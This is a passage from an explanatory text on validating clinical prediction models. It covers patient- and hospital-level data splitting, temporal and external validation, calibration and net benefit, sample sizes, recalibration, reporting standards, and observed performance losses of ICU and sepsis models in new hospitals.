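In the surgical team's cohort each patient has one row, so holding out a row is the same as holding out a patient. In many other clinical datasets, a patient may contribute data from two eyes, ten scans or an hour of brain recordings, and the patients may come from several hospitals over many years. The score's meaning then depends on what the analyst holds out. Holding out single records shows how well a model handles another record from patients already in the training data. To learn how well it would do for new patients or in a new hospital, the analyst has to hold out whole patients or whole hospitals.

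### Recognising the person instead of the disease

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four people, each of whom walks at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. If the analyst holds out the slower healthy person, the nearest speeds on both sides belong to people with Parkinson's, so the model misclassifies this person. It misclassifies the faster patient for the same reason, and its accuracy is about 50%. If each person has ten records and the analyst assigns them to folds at random, nearly every held-out record has exact matches in the training set with the correct diagnosis. Accuracy then rises to 100%, although the model has only learned to tell the four people apart.

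Baygin and colleagues constructed a larger example with 600 segments of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, 20 from each of 30 people. Half the people have the condition. Ten-fold cross-validation on randomly assigned segments gives an accuracy of 97%. Leaving out one person at a time gives 71%, with individual results between 50% and 95%. The numbers are made up for teaching, but the mechanism is realistic. A person's anatomy, electrode contact and habits of movement leave similar traces in all of their segments. With random folds, about 17 of a person's other 19 segments are in the training set, each labelled with that person's diagnosis.

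Using more folds doesn't help, because leaving out one segment at a time still keeps the other 19 in training. Repeating the procedure makes the wrong estimate look more stable without correcting it.

The resemblance between a person's segments also reduces the effective sample size. With N records, m per person, and a correlation ρ between records from the same person, it is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

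If 600 segments come from 30 people, with 20 segments each and a correlation of 0.6 between segments from the same person, the effective sample size is about 48. A claim about new people is still based on 30 people, even if their recordings are divided into more segments.

### An accuracy of 0.91 or 0.66

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, measured the effect in 72 people who had had a knee ligament reconstructed 6 to 24 months earlier. Each participant hopped sideways several times while cameras and force plates recorded the movement, which produced 623 usable hops. The models predicted from a single hop whether the person was afraid of another injury. The label came from one questionnaire item, so it was the same for all of a person's hops. Half the participants had high fear.

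The researchers ran ten algorithms with fixed settings. They first used stratified ten-fold cross-validation, ignoring whose hops they were, and then left out one whole participant at a time. Five of the results were:

| Algorithm | Accuracy, hops split at random | Accuracy, whole participants left out |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
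| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Labelling every hop "low fear" would score 0.52, so extra trees, a method that combines many randomised decision trees, loses most of its apparent skill when tested on new participants. Flexible methods gained most from the random split. For example, k-nearest neighbours classifies a hop by the most similar hops in the training set, and under the random split many of those probably came from the same person. Logistic regression has only one weight for each of the ten features, so it is less able to memorise individuals, but it still gained six points.

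The random split was also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. The ten algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.91 with the random split, but all scored between 0.63 and 0.69 when participants were held out.

Even the 0.66 may be slightly too high. Karbalaie and colleagues ranked 624 features on the pooled data and chose ten before they made any folds, so the labels of held-out participants influenced the choice. The figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.04, because accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.34.

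In a 2017 review of 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from smartphones or wearable sensors, Saeb and colleagues found that 28 had made this mistake by splitting records at random. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the papers that held out whole people. The two groups of papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often. The review is old and covers one field, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is now.

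Training on a person's records can help a model classify that person's other records, even when the label changes from record to record. In the same paper, Saeb and colleagues used phone sensors to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, in up to 30 people. Identity alone does not determine the activity, but examples of how a particular person walks help the model recognise that person's walking. With only two people, the error was 2% when they split records at random and 27% when they trained on one person and tested on the other.

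### Is splitting by person always right?

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who reviewed that paper, published their views with its authors' reply in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017).

Little accepted that complex models can confuse identity with disease, but he doubted that a different split would solve the problem. His main argument was that random splitting is valid when records cluster by person but are otherwise independent, meaning that once the person is known, one record doesn't help predict the next. As an example, he showed voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease in which successive measurements were almost uncorrelated. With a random split of such data, he argued, the training and test sets follow the same distribution. Leaving out a whole person breaks that match, so the model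 has to predict for someone unlike anyone in its training set and may do badly because part of the pattern is missing. On this view, some of the drop in accuracy comes from the split itself.

He also warned that readers might trust a result simply because the study had followed the recommended procedure of holding out whole people. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model may detect age instead of disease, and this procedure will not reveal it. He suggested trying both kinds of split, treating a large difference between the results as a warning, and then removing its cause.

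Saeb's group replied that a diagnostic model has to work for people who were not in the study, and that testing on held-out people imitates this. They wrote that with random splitting in a small cohort, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They agreed that splitting by person is wrong for some purposes. A model that follows a known patient over time should learn from that patient's earlier records and be tested on later ones, because a random split would let it use later records to predict earlier ones.

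Varoquaux similarly argued that a model's intended use should determine how the data are split. He agreed with Little that changing the split can measure a confounding effect but cannot remove it. He also advised against test sets containing only one person, preferring to hold out 10% to 20% of the data many times.

For diagnosis in new patients, the reply is the stronger argument. Little's independence assumption holds for a fixed set of people, so random splitting correctly estimates performance on more records from those people. But new patients are outside that set, so the mismatch he objects to will also occur in the clinic. His warning about age still holds, because no split of a cohort can remove a confounder that affects every patient in it.

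### Keeping a person's records together

Grouped k-fold cross-validation does this by randomly assigning people, rather than records, to folds, so all of a person's records go into the same fold. If the training procedure includes tuning, the inner folds also have to keep each person's records together. Otherwise, the inner loop may select settings that help the model recognise individuals.

Grouping doesn't have to take much computing. Karbalaie and colleagues also divided their participants into three groups, which took three fits per algorithm instead of 72 and gave accuracies between 0.62 and 0.67. Grouping does make it harder to balance the outcome across folds, because all of a person's records have to stay in the same fold. The analyst also has to decide whether each record or each person counts equally in the average. If every record counts equally, patients with long hospital stays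 and many measurements dominate the result.

Scans are nested within eyes, eyes within patients and patients within hospitals, so an analyst who holds out a unit at any level must also hold out everything nested within it. In another constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, with 400 eyes from 200 patients, accuracy was 95% when a patient's two eyes could fall in different folds and 81.5% when they were kept together.

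Grouping records by patient requires patient identifiers, which public datasets don't always include. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources. Four of the sources had no patient identifiers. One of these four had 22,353 published recordings from 19,147 patients, so some patients must appear more than once, but users of the public files could not tell which.

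### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Patients from the same hospital also resemble each other, and a model can use those similarities to predict outcomes. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 bowel operations, with 40 leaks in one and 8 in the other, and their laboratories use different CRP assays. A model that identifies the hospital from the assay, and predicts that hospital's leak rate for every patient, has an AUC of 0.72 in the combined data but only 0.5 within either hospital. Cross-validation with random folds would give 0.72, because the folds mix patients from both hospitals.

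Internal-external cross-validation, or leave-one-hospital-out, avoids this:

1. Fit a model to the patients of all hospitals. This is the model for later use.
2. Set one hospital aside and repeat the whole training procedure on the others.
3. Test that model's discrimination and calibration in the hospital set aside.
4. Repeat for each hospital, and report the separate results as well as their average.

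Collins and colleagues prefer holding out each hospital in turn to developing a model in some hospitals and testing it once in the rest, because it shows how performance varies between hospitals and lets the final model use all the data. The results estimate how well the training procedure would do in another similar hospital.

Leinonen and colleagues used four algorithms to compare cross-validation estimates with performance on ECG sources not used in the cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation overestimated performance, whether the data came from one source or several. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates with almost no average error, but they varied more.

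The drop can be large even among nearby hospitals. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (2026) tested models that identify the cause of a respiratory infection, using about 21,400 samples from seven hospitals in the Chinese province of Sichuan. The AUC, averaged over the pathogens, was 0.77 in internal validation and 0.68 on held-out hospitals. Among the held-out hospitals, it was 0.74 at one in Ya'an and 0.65 at a children's hospital in Chengdu.

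### How few hospitals limit the estimate

The number of hospitals matters as much as the number of patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a heart failure study that could leave out each of 225 general practices in turn. Efthimiou and colleagues describe HIV models that researchers tested by leaving out one of three countries.

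Three results say little about a fourth. Suppose a team measures the AUC precisely in m hospitals, and the results have a standard deviation of 0.05. If hospitals vary according to a normal distribution, the AUC in one more hospital should, with 95% probability, lie within

average ± t × 0.05 × √(1 + 1/m)

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is 4.30 for three hospitals, 2.78 for five and 2.09 for twenty. The margin is 0.25 with three hospitals, 0.15 with five and 0.11 with twenty. If the average AUC is 0.80, three hospitals leave open anything from 0.55 to a perfect score in the next one. Adding patients in the same three hospitals would not change this.

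Real teams also measure each hospital's AUC with error. With 20 leaks and 80 other patients at each of five hospitals, the highest and lowest AUCs would typically differ by about 0.14, even if the model worked equally well at all of them. A random-effects meta-analysis separates this chance variation from real differences between hospitals. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* used this method with Norway's four health regions and a fifth group of private hospitals. Merging hospitals into regions makes each test more precise but leaves fewer tests.

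Averaging accuracy across held-out centres can also hide poor performance at one of them. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, random folds across three centres give an accuracy of 93%, while leaving out each centre in turn gives 89%, 80% and 61%. The average of those three results is 77%, which would be of little use to a hospital that resembles the third centre.

### What the held-out hospital still shares

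A hospital that takes part in a joint study differs less from the other participants than an outside hospital does. The Sichuan hospitals followed the same surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow over the same period, so the researchers call their test "quasi-external". If all seven hospitals follow the protocol in deciding whom to test and how, leaving one out cannot show how the model performs where doctors test different patients.

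If a committee applies one definition of a leak at all the hospitals in a study, the outcome is also defined the same way in every held-out hospital as in the training data, but a hospital outside the study may count only leaks that need another operation.

Data cleaning can also make the hospitals' data more alike. To combine the ECG sources, Leinonen and colleagues worked with two cardiologists to translate the diagnoses from Shandong Provincial Hospital into the coding system of the other four sources. The Shandong codes did not show whether an abnormal ECG had a normal basic rhythm (sinus rhythm), so the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the other four sources and used it to fill in the missing labels. When Shandong is the held-out source, some of the sinus rhythm labels treated as correct therefore come from a model fitted to the training sources. The researchers also excluded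 a Russian database because its recordings were few and long compared with the rest. These decisions were reasonable, and some were necessary to create a common dataset, but a new hospital's data arrive without such preparation.

*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* recommends leaving out one cluster at a time rather than relying on a single external validation, but notes that developers normally do this themselves, right after building the model. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* adds that good results do not guarantee that a model will work in care settings missing from the dataset. As in ordinary cross-validation, the final model remains untested, and testing it requires an independent cohort.

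### Splitting by date

Random folds use patients from 2025 to help predict outcomes in 2022, which no hospital can do. To imitate real use, the surgical team could sort its 100 operations by date, develop the model on the first 75 patients and test it on the last 25. A rolling version makes more use of the data and still trains each model only on patients who came before those it is tested on. The team would train on the first 40 patients and test on the next 20, then train on the first 60 and test on the next 20, then train on the first 80 and test on the last 20.

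Holding out a later time period estimates how well a model performs at the same hospital after its development. It can reveal the effect of a new surgeon, a new assay or a change in which patients the hospital operates on, which random folds would spread evenly across the training and test sets. But it covers only the changes that happened at that hospital during the test period. If the laboratory changed its CRP assay in that time, the result shows the effect of that change but doesn't predict the effect of the next one.

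When a cohort is small, splitting it by date gives a very imprecise estimate of sensitivity. A test set of the last 25 patients would include about five with a leak, so one more missed leak would lower the sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

When a team splits data by date, the training patients' outcomes must be known by the cut-off, because a patient who had surgery the day before it may develop a leak a week later. Some patients may also have admissions on both sides of the cut-off. If the model is meant for new patients, the team should test it only on people first admitted after the cut-off. If it is meant to follow known patients, their earlier records belong in the training set.

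### Pretrained models and test cases they have already met

If a model was pretrained on the test patients and their outcomes, neither rearranging the folds nor leaving out whole hospitals can remove those patients from its pretraining data. The five ECG sources above are all public, so the developers of a later model could have pretrained it on all of them.

Testing a model on cases from its training data inflates its measured accuracy by an amount that depends on how many of the test cases were in that data and how much of them the model retains. Suppose its accuracy on new patients is 70%, and it has memorised the outcomes of 30 of the 100 test patients. It will classify about 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 of the 100 correctly. Pretraining on the test patients' scans without their diagnoses is less serious, but the model may still perform better on those scans than on new ones.

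A team can test whether a language model has memorised a patient's record by giving it the beginning and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion of unusual details is strong evidence of memorisation. A failure to complete the record proves little, because the model may retain the link between the patient's characteristics and the outcome without being able to reproduce the text.

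Testing is safer on records that cannot have been in the pretraining data, such as records that never left the hospital or those of patients whose outcomes occurred after the developer stopped collecting data. To use these later patients, the team needs to know when collection stopped and to check the date again whenever the developer updates the model. If accuracy is lower in the later patients, contamination could have inflated the earlier results, or the patients or their care could have changed.

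## How an external validation is carried out and read

An external validation tests the final model on new patients by comparing its predicted risks with what happened to them. Cross-validation does not test that model, however the folds are arranged. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) sets out five steps for external validation: obtain a suitable dataset, calculate the predictions, measure their accuracy, assess whether they would lead to better decisions, and report the results clearly.

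### Freezing the model

To test the surgical team's leak model, a second hospital needs everything that turns a patient's record into a risk: the formula, the units, and the rule for missing CRP results. If the model is a neural network, it may be available only as a software file or through the developer's server. The testers should then record the version, so that an update doesn't change the model unnoticed during the test.

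The model must stay unchanged during an external validation. If the second hospital refits the weights to its own patients, it has built another model, and the result shows only that the training procedure works there too. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes such a case. PHREND, a German model, predicts which drug will work best for a person with multiple sclerosis. Mansmann and Ön's group used the same modelling strategy on a large French dataset and got similar results, which they call a conceptual validation. As far as they know, PHREND itself has had only limited external validation.

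Smaller changes to the model are easier to miss. Riley and colleagues validate a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. One predictor is the number of electrocardiogram leads that show a particular abnormality, and the formula subtracts the development cohort's average, 3.99954, from that number. Testers have to subtract the same value even if the average among their own patients is 5. Software that automatically centres each variable on the new data would shift every score and could hide that the new patients are sicker.

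### Finding suitable patients

The testers next define the target population, the patients for whom doctors would use the model. For the leak model, this might be adults two days after a bowel operation who have no diagnosed leak. Riley and colleagues observe that most validations instead use whatever data are convenient. For example, the research database UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its participants does not show how a model performs in anyone older or younger.

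The dataset must contain the same predictors, measured in the same way and available when doctors would use the model. If the second hospital records CRP in milligrams per decilitre, a value of 150 milligrams per litre appears as 15. Without a conversion, the model gives a 70-year-old with that result a risk of 15% instead of 40%.

The outcome needs the same care. If surgeons at the second hospital scan only patients with a high CRP, they will find more of the small leaks in those patients and miss them in others, which makes a model that includes CRP look better than it is. Ideally, whoever decides whether a patient had a leak does not know the predictor values.

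Missing values are harder to deal with, and Riley and colleagues describe their handling in external validation as unresolved. If the developers specified a rule for missing values, the testers should assess the model with that rule. Otherwise, they may have to try several rules.

### Later patients, other hospitals and other settings

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 guidance papers and describes three common designs for external validation. One is temporal validation, which tests the model on more recent patients, often from the same hospital. Some authors consider it a weak form of external validation because little else may have changed.

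Geographical validation tests the model in another place, and domain validation tests it in another kind of care, such as general practice for a model developed in hospital. Domain validation is the most demanding test because the patients' whole range of illness is different.

Labels such as "geographical" describe a test only roughly. Riley and colleagues developed a heart attack model on 2,188 patients in the western United States and tested it on the other 38,642 patients in the same trial. The test is geographical, but both groups had met the same entry criteria. A hospital that admits frailer patients would be a harder test.

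### Calibration intercept and slope

Every predicted risk p corresponds to a score of ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. To find the calibration intercept, a, the testers fit

log-odds of a leak = a + score

to the new patients, keeping the weight of the score at 1. An intercept of 0 means that the model predicts the right number of leaks in total, and a negative one means that it predicts too many.

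Suppose the model gives each of 200 patients a risk of 20%, but only 16 of them, or 8%, have a leak. Then

a = ln(0.08/0.92) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −2.442 + 1.386 = −1.056

The same error appears in a simpler measure, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes. The model predicted 40 leaks and 16 occurred, so the ratio is 0.4.

For the calibration slope, b, the weight of the score is free to vary:

log-odds of a leak = c + b × score

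Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and 50 patients have a predicted risk of 50%. The model predicts 10 + 25 = 35 leaks, and 35 occur, so the calibration intercept is 0. But 16 of these leaks are in the low-risk group and 19 in the high-risk group, which gives observed risks of 16% and 38%. The slope is the difference between the observed log-odds divided by the difference between the predicted ones:

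b = (ln(0.38/0.62) − ln(0.16/0.84)) / (ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.10/0.90)) = 1.168 / 2.197 = 0.53

The predictions are correct on average but much too extreme.

Riley and colleagues' two worked examples also show, in real data, that a poorly calibrated model can look well calibrated if a paper reports only its observed/expected ratio or only its calibration slope. Their heart attack model had an observed/expected ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. Their breast cancer recurrence model, tested on 686 German patients, had a slope of 1.10, but recurrences were 27% more frequent than predicted.

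The two measures may not show which predicted risks are wrong, so Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. In the heart attack data, the curve shows that predictions up to about 15% were accurate and those above 20% were too high. Many papers instead divide patients into ten groups and plot one point for each. In these data, nine of the ten points would have been below a predicted risk of 20%, and the plot would have hidden most of the overprediction.

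Riley and colleagues think the model may still be useful despite this error. Doctors would probably treat a patient the same way whether the risk of death was high or very high. They are more likely to change their decision at predicted risks of 5% to 10%, where the model was accurate.

### AUC and net benefit

The testers calculate the AUC from the predictions of a single model, so they don't have to combine folds. Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures in 2024 and recommend reporting the AUC with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

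Net benefit puts the model's correct and false alarms on one scale. With n patients and a risk threshold t, above which doctors act,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the weight given to a false alarm. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless scans cancel out the benefit of finding one leak.

Suppose 16 of 200 patients at the second hospital have a leak, and the model gives 60 patients a risk of at least 10%. Of these, 13 have a leak and 47 do not. The net benefit is

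13/200 − (47/200) × (1/9) = 0.065 − 0.026 = 0.039

This is equivalent to finding about four leaks per 100 patients with no unnecessary scans. The model has to beat both scanning nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and scanning everybody, which has a net benefit of 16/200 − (184/200) × (1/9) = −0.022.

Poor calibration lowers the net benefit even when the ranking of patients is unchanged. If the model overestimated every patient's risk, it might flag 140 patients, including all 16 with a leak. Its AUC would be the same, but its net benefit would fall to 0.011.

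Clinicians and patients should choose the threshold before the analysis, and researchers should not search for the value that gives the best result. Reasonable people will choose different thresholds, so researchers plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of them. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries led to a range of 5% to 40% for a model that helps to choose between advanced and conservative surgery for ovarian tumours. At 5%, a clinician accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer properly treated, and at 40%, up to 1.5.

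The breast cancer model shows why a model should be compared with simple alternatives. Its AUC for recurrence within five years was 0.71, but at risk thresholds below 38%, using it was no better than treating everyone. A decision curve shows, at best, what would happen if doctors followed the model, so it doesn't replace an impact study.

### How many patients a validation needs

In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) repeatedly drew samples from a large dataset to test six published models. They concluded that a validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more.

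With fewer, the AUC is very uncertain. The following intervals use the Hanley–McNeil approximation for a model with an AUC of 0.80 where 20% of patients have a leak:

| Patients with a leak | All patients | 95% interval for the AUC | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 250 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.11 |
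| 200 | 1,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.08 |

In the invented paper at the start, the model had an AUC of 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.86 in 45 patients from a second hospital. If nine of those 45 had the outcome, the confidence interval around 0.86 runs from 0.70 to 1, so the result is compatible with either no drop in performance or a very large one.

Current guidance treats 100 or 200 events as a starting point. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for each model from the expected frequency of the outcome, the expected AUC and the spread of predicted risks. Their example is a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% do. Estimating the AUC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, of whom 149 deteriorate. Estimating the calibration slope with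 an interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate, so the study needs 949 patients to estimate both this precisely.

Calibration is usually the hardest aspect of performance to estimate precisely in a small validation. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validations of the covid-19 model with 100 patients each, assuming that its predictions were exactly right. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, observed risks on the estimated calibration curves still ranged from 0 to about 30%. With 949 patients, the curves typically differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points. A team therefore learns little from a calibration plot based on 100 patients, whether it looks good or bad.

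Mansmann and Ön suggest that researchers with a fairly small dataset consider validating an existing model before developing a new one. A validation on so little data will be imprecise too, but a later meta-analysis can combine it with others, whereas another overfitted model is of little use.

### Why the AUC can change when the model is right

The AUC depends partly on how much patients differ in risk. If they are all about equally likely to have a leak, even a perfect model can hardly rank them. The AUC can therefore be lower at the second hospital than at the first even if the model was not overfitted and there are enough patients to rule out chance.

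The effect is easy to calculate for a rare outcome. Suppose the logarithm of true risk is normally distributed across patients, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts every risk correctly.

1. Patients with higher risks are over-represented among those who have the outcome, in proportion to their risk. This shifts the distribution of their log-risks upwards by s², so the mean is μ + s² and the standard deviation is still s.
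2. The outcome is rare, so the patients without it have almost the same distribution as everyone, with mean μ and standard deviation s.
3. The difference between a random patient with the outcome and one without it therefore has mean s² and standard deviation s√2.
4. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC ≈ Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1.0 the AUC is 0.76, and with s = 0.6 it is 0.66. If the median risk is 2%, the first value means that 95% of patients have risks between about 0.3% and 14%. The second narrows this range to between 0.6% and 6.5%. The AUC falls by ten points although every prediction is still correct.

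Overfitting can produce the same fall. Suppose the predicted log-risks at the new hospital still have a standard deviation of 1.0, but the true differences between patients are only 60% as large as the model predicts. The AUC is again Φ(0.6/√2) = 0.66. The calibration slope and the spread of predictions distinguish the two cases:

| Patients | Spread of predicted log-risks | Calibration slope | AUC |
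|---|---|---|---|
| Original population, correct model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| More uniform patients, correct model | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Equally varied patients, predictions too extreme | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

A calibration slope of 0.6 at a new hospital doesn't prove overfitting, because the predictors may have weaker effects there or the staff may measure them less precisely. These explanations are more likely if careful internal validation gave a slope close to 1. A model can also have a higher AUC in a more varied population without being any better.

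This is why Thomas Debray and colleagues recommend measuring how closely the validation patients resemble the development patients (2015 framework, summarised in part 2 of Riley and colleagues' guidance). The simplest way is to compare the mean and spread of the model's scores in the two groups. If the groups are similar, the validation tests reproducibility, and a large drop in performance points to overfitting. If they differ, the validation tests transportability, and some change in the AUC is normal.

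van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that the direction of cause and effect determines which measure should change. When predictors such as age and cholesterol help to cause a future heart attack, a new case mix means a different distribution of predictors. The risk for a given set of predictors stays the same, so a well-calibrated model remains calibrated while its AUC changes. Diagnosis usually runs the other way, because the disease causes the symptoms. A new case mix then means that the disease is more or less common, which leaves the AUC unchanged but disturbs the calibration.

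On this view, stable results on both measures suggest that the two populations hardly differed, so they are weaker evidence of robustness than a change in the expected measure. The argument depends on the assumption that the hospital affects only the causes and not how they produce their effects, and a new assay or treatment would violate it. Van Amsterdam checked the argument against 1,170 validations of cardiovascular models and found that AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as predicted. Only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak.

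The leak model fits neither pattern, because age may contribute to a leak, but a high CRP two days after the operation may result from a leak that has already begun. A change in case mix could therefore alter both the model's AUC and calibration.

### Adjusting the model to the new hospital

If a model ranks patients well but its risks are wrong, Binuya and colleagues report a consensus in favour of adjusting it over building a new one. The smallest adjustment corrects the intercept. In the example with 16 leaks instead of 40, the second hospital would add −1.056 to every score:

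new score = −5.06 + 0.03 × age + 0.01 × CRP

A patient with an original risk of 40% now has a risk of 19%. If the predictions are also too extreme, the hospital can correct both the intercept and the slope. With the 150 patients from the slope example, c is −0.49 and b is 0.53, which gives

new score = −2.6 + 0.016 × age + 0.005 × CRP

Neither correction changes the order in which the model ranks patients, so neither can improve the AUC. To improve it, the hospital has to re-estimate the weights separately (called revision) or add a predictor. Both require more patients. Re-estimating the weights from a small local dataset alone can overfit as badly as building a new model, and it discards much of the information from the original cohort. One way to choose is to use statistical tests to compare the options and take the least extensive one that significantly improves the fit.

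Before adjusting the model, the hospital should ask why the predicted risks were too high. If its surgeons already use the model and successfully treat the patients it flags, fewer of those patients will have the outcome. Recalibration would then lower the predicted risks of the patients who need treatment most. Binuya and colleagues found no guidance for this situation in the literature up to January 2022.

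In the patients used for the adjustment, the adjusted model's calibration is perfect by construction, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so this result is only apparent performance. The correction is also uncertain. With 16 leaks among 200 patients, the 95% interval for the intercept runs from about −1.57 to −0.55, which gives a range of 12% to 28% for the patient whose corrected risk is 19%. A paper should therefore report the original model's performance first and test the adjusted version on patients who were not used for the adjustment.

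### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two documents now set the standard for describing and judging this work. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist of what authors should report, whether they use regression or machine learning. It replaces a 2015 version. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives readers questions for judging a study, 16 about the model's development and 18 about its testing.

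| | What authors report under TRIPOD+AI | What assessors check with PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | All model-building steps, including tuning, and the method of internal validation | Whether resampling repeated all of those steps, and whether a data split avoided leakage |
| External validation | How they calculated the predictions, how the new data differ from the development data, and any updating with the performance that followed | Whether the new patients, predictors and outcome suit the intended use |
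| Both | Reasons for the sample size, and performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups | Whether the sample size was reasonable, and whether the study measured calibration, discrimination and net benefit appropriately |

TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still be poor. A paper that openly describes choosing predictors before making the folds meets the reporting requirement, but an assessor using PROBAST+AI would count that order as a flaw.

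PROBAST+AI assesses the quality of a model's development separately from the risk of bias in its test. A careful external validation can give a trustworthy estimate of how badly a poorly built model performs. Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias, which is systematic error, from the imprecision of a small sample. For example, an unbiased test on 45 patients still gives a very wide confidence interval.

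PROBAST+AI doesn't always require external validation. Assessors may rate the risk of bias as low if the developers used a large dataset and sound internal validation, provided the patients, predictors and outcome raise no concerns. This exception would not apply to a cohort of 100, and a low rating given under it doesn't cover transportability.

Many models reach patients without external validation. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use. Researchers had externally validated 27% of them and had assessed calibration during development and internal validation for 32%.

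## What happens to performance in new hospitals

A model tested unchanged in another hospital usually ranks patients less well than it did where it was built. The loss is typically modest, but results vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any single model.

### The loss in intensive care

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent count of how often intensive care models are tested in new hospitals. It covers 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn of events such as death, sepsis or kidney injury. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) included external validation in a different hospital, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to about 24% in the latest period covered.

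Among the 82 studies that reported an AUC, the AUC was on average 0.037 lower in new data than in internal validation (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model with an AUC of 0.85 in internal validation would typically have about 0.81 in new data, losing roughly a tenth of its advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5). Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Almost half the models lost more than 0.05, so the median loss was close to 0.05. The average loss is probably smaller than the median because the analysis gave more weight to large studies and less to extreme results.

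Part of the loss comes from how the results were selected. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in internal validation. Its score was partly luck, so it would tend to fall in any new test, even at the same hospital. Another bias may make the loss look too small, because teams that planned an external validation may have built models that work better in new hospitals than those in the 488 studies without one. A gain as large as 0.14 probably means that the new patients were easier to rank, since moving a model to a new hospital does not improve it.

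Of the 84 validated studies, 70 used at least one of two public databases from the United States: MIMIC, which contains records from a single hospital, and eICU, which contains records from many. 36 studies used no other data. The figure of 0.037 therefore mostly describes models moved into, out of or between these two databases, and it may not apply to a hospital in Germany or Brazil. Only 14 studies used neither database, so Rockenschaub and colleagues could not estimate whether the loss is larger elsewhere.

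Many of the studies also reuse the same patients, so they provide less independent evidence than 82 separate tests would, and the real uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests. With public test data such as eICU, there is also a risk that a developer will try several designs on the data, or see which designs did well there for others, before deciding what to report.

A small drop in AUC can also hide a large loss of usefulness. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, cited by Rockenschaub and colleagues, AUCs fell only mildly in a new hospital. The organisers also used a score that rewarded warnings given between 12 hours before and 3 hours after sepsis began. By that score, using the models in the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

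### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known failure of this kind involves a commercial sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems. The model ran in hundreds of US hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 external validation at a large academic centre, where the model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations.

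If 70 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis, the model would raise an alert in 180 of the 1,000 and find about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases, so about seven in eight alerts would be false.

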